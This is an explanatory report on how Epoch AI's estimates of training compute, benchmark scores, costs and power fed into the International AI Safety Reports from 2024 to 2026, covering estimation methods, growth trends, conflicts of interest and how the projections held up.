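# Epoch AI's Data in the International AI Safety Reports, 2024 to 2026

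## What are the International AI Safety Reports, and how did Epoch AI's data come into them?

The International AI Safety Reports are a series in which independent experts summarise for governments the research on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and Turing Award winner, chairs the series. Much of the reports' evidence on how fast AI is advancing comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that estimates the computing power, data, hardware and money that go into AI models. Epoch researchers have also helped write the reports.

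The series began in November 2023, when governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, agreed to support a shared scientific report. The UK government commissioned Bengio to produce it and provided a secretariat. An interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 with contributions from 75 experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published a shorter Key Update in October 2025, explaining that the field was moving too quickly for one publication a year, and a second in November. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on 3 February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts.

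The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules of the series, which date from February 2024. Writers must synthesise existing research, state where experts agree and disagree, and not recommend policy. The UK government took inspiration partly from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research in a similar way. The chair chooses the writers and makes the final decision on the text. Governments and international bodies nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations sent nominees for the interim report, and the OECD joined them for the January 2025 report. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 nations and the same three organisations. The United States had a nominee on both earlier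 panels but is not on the 2026 list.

Because AI develops so fast, the rules allow sources that have not been peer-reviewed, as long as they are of high quality. The interim report admits that it uses some such sources and gives six criteria for judging quality. A source should make an original contribution, engage with the existing literature and interpret it accurately, discuss objections in good faith, describe its methods and the reasons for choosing them, state its limitations clearly, and have influenced the scientific community. The January 2025 report repeats the list, calling the items "indicators". None of the six concerns ties between a source and the report's writers.

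Epoch benefits from this latitude. In 2025 it published 14 reports and papers, compared with 38 short data analyses and 40 newsletter issues, by its own count (Epoch AI, 2026).

### Epoch AI, its databases and its funders

According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, Epoch began in 2021, when volunteers started collecting figures on hundreds of machine learning models. A 2022 paper on trends in training compute drew enough attention for them to found an organisation. By the end of 2025 it had 21 full-time staff and was spending about $5 million a year.

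Epoch AI's best-known product is a database of more than 3,200 AI models, the oldest from 1950, with figures for training compute, size, training data, cost and hardware. Part of it covers what Epoch calls notable models, which meet criteria such as advancing the state of the art or being highly cited. Epoch AI also keeps databases of AI chips and their sales, more than 500 large computing clusters, and AI companies' revenue and staffing. Another database records scores on over 40 benchmarks, the fixed sets of test problems that researchers use to compare models. Its staff use satellite images and building permits to gather data on data centres. Anyone may download and reuse the data. Coverage is limited by how much developers publish, as Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* acknowledges.

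Most of Epoch AI's money comes from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has given it about $47.8 million since June 2022, according to Epoch's *Our funding*. Almost half of that came in a single grant in October 2026; at the time of the 2026 edition, the total was about $21.8 million. Epoch also does paid work for clients including Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI (which commissioned its FrontierMath benchmark) and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI stocks, so it has some financial interest in the growth it measures, though it describes these investments as part of a diversified portfolio. Epoch makes no policy recommendations and says it considers editorial independence when choosing clients.

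### How Epoch estimates training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that they need scientific notation, in which 1e25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Some developers publish the figure, and Epoch records it. When they don't, Epoch's staff estimate it, mainly using two methods. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains both.

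One method counts the operations. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, so two FLOP. This is the forward pass. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change to reduce the model's error. That involves two further calculations, one for the parameters themselves and one to carry the error back to the layer before, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore adds four FLOP per parameter, which gives the usual rule of thumb:

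training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer runs the same text through the model twice, its tokens count twice. "Mixture of experts" models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

The original Transformer, the 2017 design that most current language models build on, shows how the rule works and where it is imprecise. Its developers reported 213 million parameters and 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 213 million × 7.5 billion, about 9.6e18 FLOP. In *Estimation*, the documentation for the database, Epoch AI's staff instead add up the operations layer by layer and get 7.0e18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that turn words into numbers. The model looks these values up, which takes almost no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8e18,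 close to the detailed count.

The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

The last term is necessary because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch estimates that large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak speed. Its example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020 for about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. OpenAI did not state which number format it used, so Epoch assumed 16-bit because a large company in 2020 would probably have chosen it. With 86,400 seconds in a day and an assumed share of 30%, the result is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3, or about 8.1e21 FLOP. At 50% it would be 1.35e22. Epoch prefers to count operations where it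 can, since the hardware method usually involves a guess like this.

Both methods need facts that the leading companies have increasingly kept private. For GPT-4, Epoch had to rely on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training, which makes the margin of error much wider. When even secondhand reports are lacking, Epoch can estimate compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, using models whose compute is known, and finds how much compute would explain the scores of the model in question. These estimates assume that more compute produces better scores, so they cannot be used as evidence for that relationship. Epoch labels them so that researchers can leave them out.

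Two conventions affect how to interpret the compute totals. Epoch counts low-precision and high-precision operations equally, and it records compute for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a trained model to particular uses, in a separate column. Recording fine-tuning separately made little difference while nearly all the compute went into the first stage of training.

### From single estimates to a growth rate

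Governments that want to know how fast AI is growing need a trend across many models. If training compute multiplies by the same factor every year, plotting its logarithm turns a steepening curve into a straight line. Suppose the largest models of three successive years took 1e24, 4e24 and 1.6e25 FLOP to train. The base-10 logarithms are about 24.0, 24.6 and 25.2, a rise of 0.6 a year, and 10 to the power 0.6 is about 4. In this example, compute grows fourfold a year, or doubles every six months. Real models don't fall exactly on a line, so the analyst fits the line closest to the points overall and converts its slope into a yearly factor.

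If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the whole line moves up and the slope does not change. A growth rate can thus be sound even when the individual figures are poor, provided the errors do not drift over time. They might well drift, for instance if estimates rely more on guesses as developers become more secretive. The slope also depends on the starting year and which models the analyst includes, and small differences in it compound. Epoch AI's current 90% interval for leading language models is 4x to 6x growth a year, or 64x to 216x over three years.

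### Epoch staff among the authors

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch was one of 16 people in the writing group of the interim report. He stayed on for the January 2025 report, and his colleague Anson Ho joined him in a group of 28. Both were among Epoch's seven founders and had written the guide to estimating training compute with Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, so they were helping to summarise evidence that rested partly on their own methods. Besiroglu has since left Epoch. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), he and three other employees set up Mechanize, a start-up that creates data for automating work.

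The first Key Update has no Epoch writer. Its acknowledgements thank Jean-Stanislas Denain for feedback without giving his affiliation. Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* lists him as a senior researcher. In the 2026 edition, Ho is again in the writing group, as one of 24 members alongside the lead writers, chapter leads and core writers. Denain and Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, are among the informal reviewers. The writing group also includes Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, who is apparently the Tom Davidson who sat on Epoch's board in January 2026.

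People who both produce evidence and select it for a summary may, without meaning to mislead, favour their own figures over a rival's or see fewer weaknesses in a method they designed. Readers cannot easily check for this, since the contributor lists do not show who wrote which passage. Epoch has also sold consultations to the UK department whose research series included the first two reports, and to the AI Security Institute, which hosts the secretariat. Nothing suggests that this work affected the text, but it makes Epoch less of an outsider than most of the reports' sources.

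However, the reports would still have depended on Epoch's data if its staff had been left out. Sevilla wrote in 2025 that he knew of no other organisation in the same niche, and expert assessments in any small field tend to cite their own authors. Epoch's writers were also a small minority in every group, and the contributor lists named their employer. The rules ask for openness about contributors' interests. Listing an affiliation partly meets this requirement, but policymakers cannot tell from it that the employer supplied many of the numbers.

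Outside reviewers of the January 2025 report included civil society groups and companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI joined them for the 2026 report. These companies know how much compute their own models took, so they could have noticed a badly wrong estimate, although they had no duty to correct it. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page states that neither industry nor government influenced the content, which addresses the concern about outside pressure but not the one about self-citation.

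Panel members can get drafts changed, and if they still disagree with a near-final text, they can have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* that his side had objected to how earlier drafts treated human rights and that the team dealt with the objection in later versions. His example concerns what the report should cover, whereas checking a growth rate is more technical. Epoch's publication of its data and formulas is probably the better protection there, because a sceptical reader can remove doubtful models and refit the line.

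## What did Epoch's data show once progress no longer came mainly from larger training runs?

Writing on the January 2025 report ended on 5 December 2024. Fifteen days later, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a "reasoning" model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. In a Chair's note at the front of the report, Bengio wrote that o3 had clearly beaten every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science, including one he had thought out of reach until recently. The results were partly explained by inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses to answer a request. Bengio concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but he cautioned that no public information showed how o3 handled real-world, open-ended tasks.

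Until then, the reports had used Epoch mainly for estimates of training compute, which the January 2025 report described as growing about fourfold a year. Those estimates leave out inference compute, so they could not capture gains from it. The chart in the Chair's note instead plots benchmark scores from June 2023 to December 2024. Its sources include Epoch, OpenAI, Anthropic and the developers of individual tests, and one of the benchmarks is Epoch's FrontierMath.

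### FrontierMath and the two scores for o3

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems in fields such as number theory and algebraic geometry, and more than 60 mathematicians worked on it. Each problem has one definite answer, which a computer program can check. According to Bengio and colleagues, about a quarter of the problems are at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, half need graduate-level knowledge, and the rest can take top mathematicians hours or days. Epoch keeps nearly all the problems unpublished to keep them out of models' training data. When it released the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved under 2%. OpenAI announced a score of about 25% for o3.

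OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. It owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support in a revised version of the benchmark's paper on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced o3. Its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from doing so earlier.

Criticism followed in January 2025, starting on the online forum LessWrong. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote that six mathematicians who had made significant contributions told her they had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access. Most were unsure whether they would have taken part had they known. Critics also worried about the o3 score because OpenAI could have trained on the problems or used them to choose between training methods, which would have given it an advantage other companies lacked.

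Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had been wrong not to be more transparent and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set to test whether the results held up. Epoch later explained that OpenAI would receive the 50 questions in this set but not the solutions. Withholding the solutions is a stronger safeguard than a verbal promise, which outsiders cannot check, but it was not yet in place when OpenAI announced its score.

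Besiroglu was also in the writing group of the report published at the end of January 2025. The Chair's note cites the FrontierMath paper without mentioning who funded the benchmark, although this was public by then. Policymakers reading the chart would have had no reason to suspect that the company behind the most striking result had funded one of the tests.

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, and Epoch tested it. It scored about 10%.

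Epoch suggested several reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal setup or more inference compute, and it had tested o3 on an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. An OpenAI employee also said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own benchmark, confirmed that the released model was different. TechCrunch pointed out that OpenAI's December chart had included a lower-bound score close to Epoch's result.

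This shows that a benchmark score means little unless we know how much computing power the model used, since the same model can score very differently when it has longer to work. It doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the problems. The caption in the Chair's note mentions that o3 and some other recent models benefited from more computation during testing, but gives no amounts. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, a later and harder set of FrontierMath problems, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

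### The Key Updates of October and November 2025

By the first Key Update, the pattern that o3 had suggested was well established. Bengio and colleagues wrote that many of the biggest gains of the past year had come from post-training, the stage that refines a model after its general training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching correct answers, was one of the most important techniques. Developers combined it with more inference compute so models could produce longer chains of reasoning and compare several approaches to a problem.

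However, developers had not stopped building larger models. The same Key Update, citing Epoch's database, notes that the four largest training runs so far had all produced models released in 2025. Compute estimates can show that training runs kept growing, but not how much of the improvement in performance came from larger runs rather than better methods. They are also harder to interpret when post-training uses a substantial amount of compute, because Epoch records fine-tuning compute separately.

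The Key Update used Epoch's benchmark data as evidence of better performance. One chart in the update shows scores on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from software projects that a model must fix by changing the code. The best score was almost zero at the beginning of 2024. It later rose from 41% to over 60% in less than a year.

Bengio and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this because models may have seen the test problems during training (data contamination). One analysis found up to 35% word-for-word overlap between models' output and SWE-bench Verified problems, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other coding benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which was designed to limit contamination, the top reasoning model solved 53% of medium-difficulty problems and none of the hard ones without external tools.

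Contamination could have raised the scores at both ends of Epoch's chart, which makes the size of the improvement less certain. If newer models had seen more of the test material than older ones, the true rise was smaller than 20 points. If exposure was similar, the rise may be about right even if both scores are too high. The chart doesn't show which is the case. The Key Update also reported that models still solved only 30% of tasks in a simulated software firm, which suggests that repairing isolated pieces of code was easier than doing a whole job.

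The second Key Update, in November 2025, covered technical safeguards and risk management, subjects for which estimates of training compute are of little use.

### Epoch's figures in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition relies on Epoch for both kinds of evidence. More than 20 of the 281 references in its chapter on capabilities are to work by Epoch or its researchers. At least five charts in the edition use Epoch's data, covering benchmark scores, training compute, AI companies' revenue, training costs, and the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download.

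| Quantity | Figure in the 2026 edition | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading models | Growing about 5x a year | Trend across models |
| Largest training runs | Probably above 1e26 FLOP | Estimates for individual models |
| Training data | Growing 2.5x a year | Trend across datasets |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Improving 2–6x a year | Statistical study of language models |
| Computing cost of a leading training run | About $500 million; $1–10 billion for the next generation | Estimate and projection |
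| Power for the largest run in 2030 | 4–16 gigawatts | Projection |
| One company's share of data centre AI chips | Between 10% and 40% | Estimate |
| Lag of open-weight models behind closed ones | About one year | Combined benchmark scores |

#### Compute and the projections to 2030

The growth rate for training data is unchanged from the January 2025 report, while the rate for training compute has gone from about 4x a year to 5x. Growth in compute has not necessarily sped up. One of the two sources for the new figure is a 2024 article by Epoch's Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán whose title gives a range of 4–5x, so the report's writers may have moved from one end of the range to the other. The difference is large over five years, since fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by about 1,000 and fivefold growth by about 3,000.

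The edition's projections for training compute are inconsistent. Its summary of key information says compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits, but the text a page later gives roughly 3,000-fold if the trend continues. Fivefold annual growth gives 125-fold after three years and 3,125-fold after five. Bengio and colleagues do not explain why they used the smaller number.

A technical supplement gives a third version, measured from GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023. It puts the increase by 2030 at 10,000-fold and adds that chip production could support 100,000-fold, a tenfold margin. But 10,000-fold growth over seven years is only about 3.7x a year. At 5x a year, the increase would be about 78,000-fold, which would use up most of that margin. The conclusion that chips are unlikely to hold back growth before 2030 still holds, but it is much less secure than the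 supplement suggests.

Power poses a similar problem, since Epoch projects that the largest training run of 2030 would need 4–16 gigawatts. Bengio and colleagues judge that the United States can probably build enough infrastructure for runs of about 10 gigawatts, and conclude that energy is unlikely to prevent growth this decade. However, 10 gigawatts covers only the lower and middle parts of Epoch's range. For comparison, they cite Epoch's data on planned data centres, including OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site and a Meta site in Louisiana that should exceed 2 gigawatts. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025*, another Epoch study, commissioned by Google DeepMind, also found that developers could probably overcome the potential bottlenecks to scaling, which means training models with more compute and more data.

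The edition estimates that the public internet contains about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text and that the largest training datasets are already approaching this limit. It cites a 2024 paper by Epoch's Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, but that paper's central estimate of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and repeated use, was around 300 trillion tokens. The smaller figure resembles one in the paper's 2022 draft. If it came from there, the edition made a shortage of text look closer than Epoch then believed it was.

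Money may be the tightest constraint. The cost of training leading models has grown about 3.5x a year since 2020, and the edition projects that the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Its figure of $500 million for current runs rests partly on Epoch's estimate for one model, xAI's Grok 4, so it is a rough guide to what other companies pay. Epoch's revenue chart is relevant to whether companies can afford to continue. Bengio and colleagues describe the planned investments as a bet on uncertain returns and warn that compute growth would slow substantially without the revenue.

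They also state that research and development accounts for most of AI companies' spending on compute, based on an Epoch analysis of only one company, OpenAI, in 2024. If other companies follow the same pattern, training runs are a limited measure of effort, because the compute for a finished model excludes most of the experiments that led to it.

#### Efficiency, and why GPT-5 used less compute

GPT-5 is the clearest case of progress without a larger training run. Epoch estimated that OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

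Bengio and colleagues use the comparison to explain algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Their estimate of its growth comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, who estimated that the efficiency of language models grew about 3x a year, though the data were consistent with anything from 2x to 6x. Over four years, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance would fall 16-fold at 2x a year and about 1,300-fold at 6x.

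The edition nevertheless states that progress at the upper bound would allow the same capabilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. Efficiency gains of only 2x to 3x a year would produce that reduction, so policymakers relying on it would underestimate how quickly compute requirements could fall if the upper bound proved right. This matters for laws that apply only to models above a compute threshold, because a developer could stay below the threshold and still match an older model that had been above it. The developer could then improve its model further with inference compute, which such thresholds do not count.

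#### Benchmarks

One of the edition's charts uses Epoch's data to compare leading models from April 2023 to November 2025 on programming, mathematics and science. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1, score much higher than earlier models on mathematics, especially on MATH, a benchmark of competition-style problems. But reasoning models were also newer and differed in other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause of the improvement. The next chart shows better evidence from an experiment by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They gave a single model varying amounts of time to compute its answers, and its scores in mathematics and science rose substantially with more time.

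The edition discusses FrontierMath at some length, reporting that in Epoch's own tests GPT-5 solved about 25% of the problems and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, roughly 20%. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had only just reached the score OpenAI announced for o3 eight months earlier. Bengio and colleagues mention neither of the o3 scores in this passage, nor OpenAI's funding. Using Epoch's measurements was an improvement on the Chair's note, since one organisation had tested the models, but leaving out the funding a year after the controversy is hard to justify.

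The reference list uses an asterisk to flag industry ties, marking work that a for-profit AI company published or that has a majority of authors from such companies. FrontierMath has no asterisk because Epoch is a nonprofit and the rule does not cover funding.

The edition also reports that experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute saw a 50% chance that AI would solve 75% of FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2030. GPT-6 Astra's result on the much harder Tier 4 exceeded that forecast within eight months of the edition's publication.

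Because individual benchmarks quickly become too easy, Epoch developed the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 of them into one scale. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. The edition uses the index to measure how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. The lag is approximately one year according to the chart's caption, and less than a year according to the main text. Knowing the lag is useful to governments that want to know how soon a capability will be available to anyone, without the developer's safeguards.

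One chart takes its numbers from Stanford's AI Index but uses Epoch's criteria for which models are "notable". It shows where developers built the notable models of 2024, with 64.5% in the United States, 24.2% in China and 12.3% in the rest of the world. These shares add up to 101%, so at least one is slightly wrong. The chart is not a ranking of capability, because a model can also count as notable for its number of users or its training cost.

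For its outlook to 2030, the edition relies more on another organisation, METR, which measures the length of software tasks AI can complete. METR estimated that this length had been doubling about every seven months. If the trend continued, AI would handle tasks lasting several days by 2030. Epoch's projections cover whether developers could obtain the compute for continued progress, and METR's trend describes what the resulting systems might do, but neither establishes how much compute a particular capability will require.

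Benchmarks come closer than compute to measuring what governments want to know, but they cover only tasks that someone has turned into a test with clear scoring. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says that evaluations are falling behind the progress they were meant to measure and that doubts about their reliability are growing. Epoch found the same limitation in its own index when it tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work in November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none met the standard it expects of employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top the index.

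## How accurate were the estimates, and did the projections for 2026 hold?

According to the interim report, the estimates in its chart of training compute should be accurate to within a factor of two, or a factor of five for recent models such as GPT-4, whose developers had not disclosed the details. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1e25 FLOP to train, so a factor of five either way gives a range from about 4e24 to 1e26. The low end is below 1e25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers, and the high end is close to Epoch's estimate of 1.5e26 for Claude Opus 4, which was released two years later.

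The same error distorts a growth rate much less. If compute grew 4.1x a year for 14 years and the estimate for the last model is five times too high, the measured rate rises only to 4.6x a year. Over three years, it would rise to 7x. A single bad estimate has even less effect on a line fitted through hundreds of models. Long-run rates are therefore fairly reliable, but recent changes in the growth rate are hard to detect. When Epoch AI measured growth between February 2022 and May 2024 alone, it got 4.4x a year with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x.

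Epoch's own margin for GPT-4 is wider than the interim report's factor of five. The Epoch AI documentation labels estimates "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", meaning within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 respectively at 90% confidence, and gives GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative". A factor of 31 would put GPT-4 anywhere from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The interim report's margin looks too narrow by comparison, though a later Epoch list rates GPT-4 one grade higher, as "low-precision".

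### What developers no longer disclose

That list, from mid-2025, covers 33 models that Epoch AI believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train. Only nine have a "high-precision" figure. Eight have no figure, including OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were some of the most capable models of their time.

For several others, Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Five of the seven tests it lists came out too high, the worst (for DeepSeek-v2) by a factor of 4.6. Some overestimation is to be expected, because newer models perform better for the same compute, so a curve fitted to older models will overstate the compute of newer ones. Epoch left the compute figure for Gemini 2.0 Pro blank because of this problem. If the problem affected more entries over time,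 it would make the estimated trend too steep.

Two reasonable guesses at GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of about three. The list gives 6.4e25 FLOP, inferred from benchmarks. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) assumed that OpenAI had spent around $200 million on the model's pre-training, the first, general stage of training. At the ratio of cost to compute that Epoch estimates for xAI's Grok 4, that money would buy about 2e26 FLOP.

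### How the choice of models changes the growth rate

Epoch first put the growth of training compute at about 4x a year in February 2022. In May 2024, with three times as many estimates, it repeated the analysis for several groups of models.

| Models included | Period up to May 2024 | Growth per year (90% interval) | Growth over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | From 2010 | 4.1x (3.7–4.6x) | 69x |
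| Ten largest at each date | From 2010 | 5.3x (4.9–5.7x) | 149x |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | From 2018 | 4.2x (3.6–4.9x) | 74x |
| Ten largest, with the AlphaGo systems | From 2018 | 3.3x (2.8–4.1x) | 36x |
| Notable language models | From June 2017 | 9.5x (7.4–12.2x) | 857x |
| Ten largest language models | From mid-2020 | 5.0x (3.1–7.3x) | 125x |

The AlphaGo systems played the board game Go, and most of their training compute went into simulating games. Two unusual models out of hundreds are enough to halve the three-year projection. The language-model figure of 9.5x is also misleading, because language models started small and were catching up with the rest of the field until around 2020. Epoch AI recommended 4x to 5x a year to summarize the recent trend, but acknowledged that it could not rule out an acceleration.

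The later revisions are small. Epoch AI now gives growth of 4.4x a year for models since 2010, and its *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, gives 5x a year for leading language models since 2020. The rates differ mainly because the second covers a narrower group and a later period.

The database also misses models. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced notable models whose compute it can estimate, and it warns that the number of published models above 1e23 FLOP could easily be four times higher than its projections. Missing small models has little effect on a trend among the largest ones, but missing a large model that a company keeps private has more.

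### The projection for the end of 2026

The interim report projected that, if trends continued, some models trained by the end of 2026 would use 40 to 100 times the compute of the largest models published in 2023. That is growth of 3.4x to 4.6x a year over three years. If the baseline is GPT-4, at about 2e25 FLOP, the projected range is 8e26 to 2e27 FLOP. If it is Google's Gemini Ultra, which was released in December 2023 and which Epoch AI estimates at 5e25 FLOP, the range is 2e27 to 5e27 FLOP, starting where the GPT-4 range ends.

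Epoch has documented no run in either range. In September 2026, a summary on its website still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5e26 FLOP by Epoch's estimate. That is about 24 times the compute used for GPT-4 and 10 times that used for Gemini Ultra. The known record had barely risen since the February 2025 release of Grok 3, which Epoch put at 4.6e26 FLOP. At 5x a year, it would have risen about 13-fold in that time.

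Even the Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, based on company statements that it describes as often vague. At the usual 30 to 50% of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, those hours would yield 2.6e26 to 4.4e26 FLOP. Faster, lower-precision arithmetic could explain why the Grok 4 figure is higher.

Companies may still be building larger models, since the hardware for a much larger training run exists. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At 30% of peak performance, a site that size would need about 55 days to reach 100 times GPT-4's training compute. But companies also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, so capacity alone does not show that anyone has done such a run.

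A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* calculated that 300 megawatts of chips running for three months at 40% of peak would produce 1.3e27 FLOP, and considered roughly 1e27 a reasonable estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* uses the same 1.3e27 figure, probably from the same reasoning. If that figure is right, Anthropic used more than 60 times the training compute of GPT-4 but only 26 times that of Gemini Ultra. Anthropic therefore plausibly reached the 40x mark measured from GPT-4, the lower starting point. Public data are not enough to determine whether anyone reached 100x.

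In September 2026 Epoch began publishing a different kind of estimate, covering the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and inference (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). These totals give an upper limit on the capacity available for training runs, but they don't show how a company divides its chips.

#### Does post-training count?

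Epoch AI estimates that when the interim report came out, developers of most language models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. After September 2024, they learned to scale up post-training for reasoning models, and by one estimate the compute used for it was growing tenfold every four months.

Epoch's database has a separate column for fine-tuning, but its article on GPT-5 uses "training compute" to mean the whole final training run, and the Grok 4 estimate appears to do the same. Comparing the largest run of 2026 with GPT-4 may therefore set a total that includes heavy post-training against one that includes almost none.

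FLOP totals are also a poor measure of how much hardware post-training uses. When Epoch AI converts compute into dollars, it assumes that chips reach 15 to 35% of peak speed in pre-training but only 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. An hour of reinforcement learning therefore adds fewer operations to the total, even though the chip costs the same. Epoch also asks whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote some of its training text.

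The shift to post-training helps explain why the most capable models were not the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute, by Epoch's estimate. Grok 4, which xAI pre-trained on more data than any earlier model, was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch expected the shift to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no published figure for its compute to check the prediction against.

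### Cost, power and data

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) used cloud rental prices to estimate that training costs grew 2.6x a year, with a 95% interval of 2.1x to 3.2x. A more detailed method gave similar growth but costs about half as high, which gives a rough sense of how uncertain any single cost figure is. Epoch now estimates growth of 3.5x a year. It also estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. If costs grew from there at either 2.6x or 3.5x a year, the first billion-dollar training run would have come in the first half of 2026, but no developer has confirmed one.

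The companies could afford a billion-dollar training run. Epoch AI estimates that computing cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of that size would be about 2.5% of its annualised spending on computing.

The interim report estimated that the energy used for training grows 3x a year, and later data support this. According to Epoch AI, better hardware made training 12 times more energy-efficient over ten years, and lower-precision arithmetic added a factor of eight. Together, these gains made training 96 times more efficient, or about 1.6x a year. If compute grows 4.4x to 5x a year, energy use should then grow 2.8x to 3.2x. Power, the rate at which a run draws energy, grows more slowly because training runs have also become longer.

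Chip supply may be the tighter limit. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If training runs grow 5x a year, their share of that supply doubles annually, which cannot go on for long.

The reports' estimate that training datasets grow 2.5x a year has had no comparable test, because the leading developers seldom publish how much text they use. In January 2026, Epoch AI still needed a funder for a study of whether data scarcity would hold back scaling, according to its *2025 impact report* (2026).

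### Algorithmic efficiency

The interim report projected that developers would use compute 3 to 20 times more efficiently by the end of 2026, in addition to the growth in compute. This was the weakest of the projections because nobody can observe efficiency directly.

In a 2024 paper, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues inferred the rate of algorithmic progress from the published results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They recorded how well each model predicted text, how large it was and how much training data it used. They then fitted an equation in which prediction errors shrink as models and datasets grow, and each passing year has the same effect as making both larger. If a later model predicted text as well as an older one with a quarter of the compute, they attributed the difference to better algorithms.

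According to the summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

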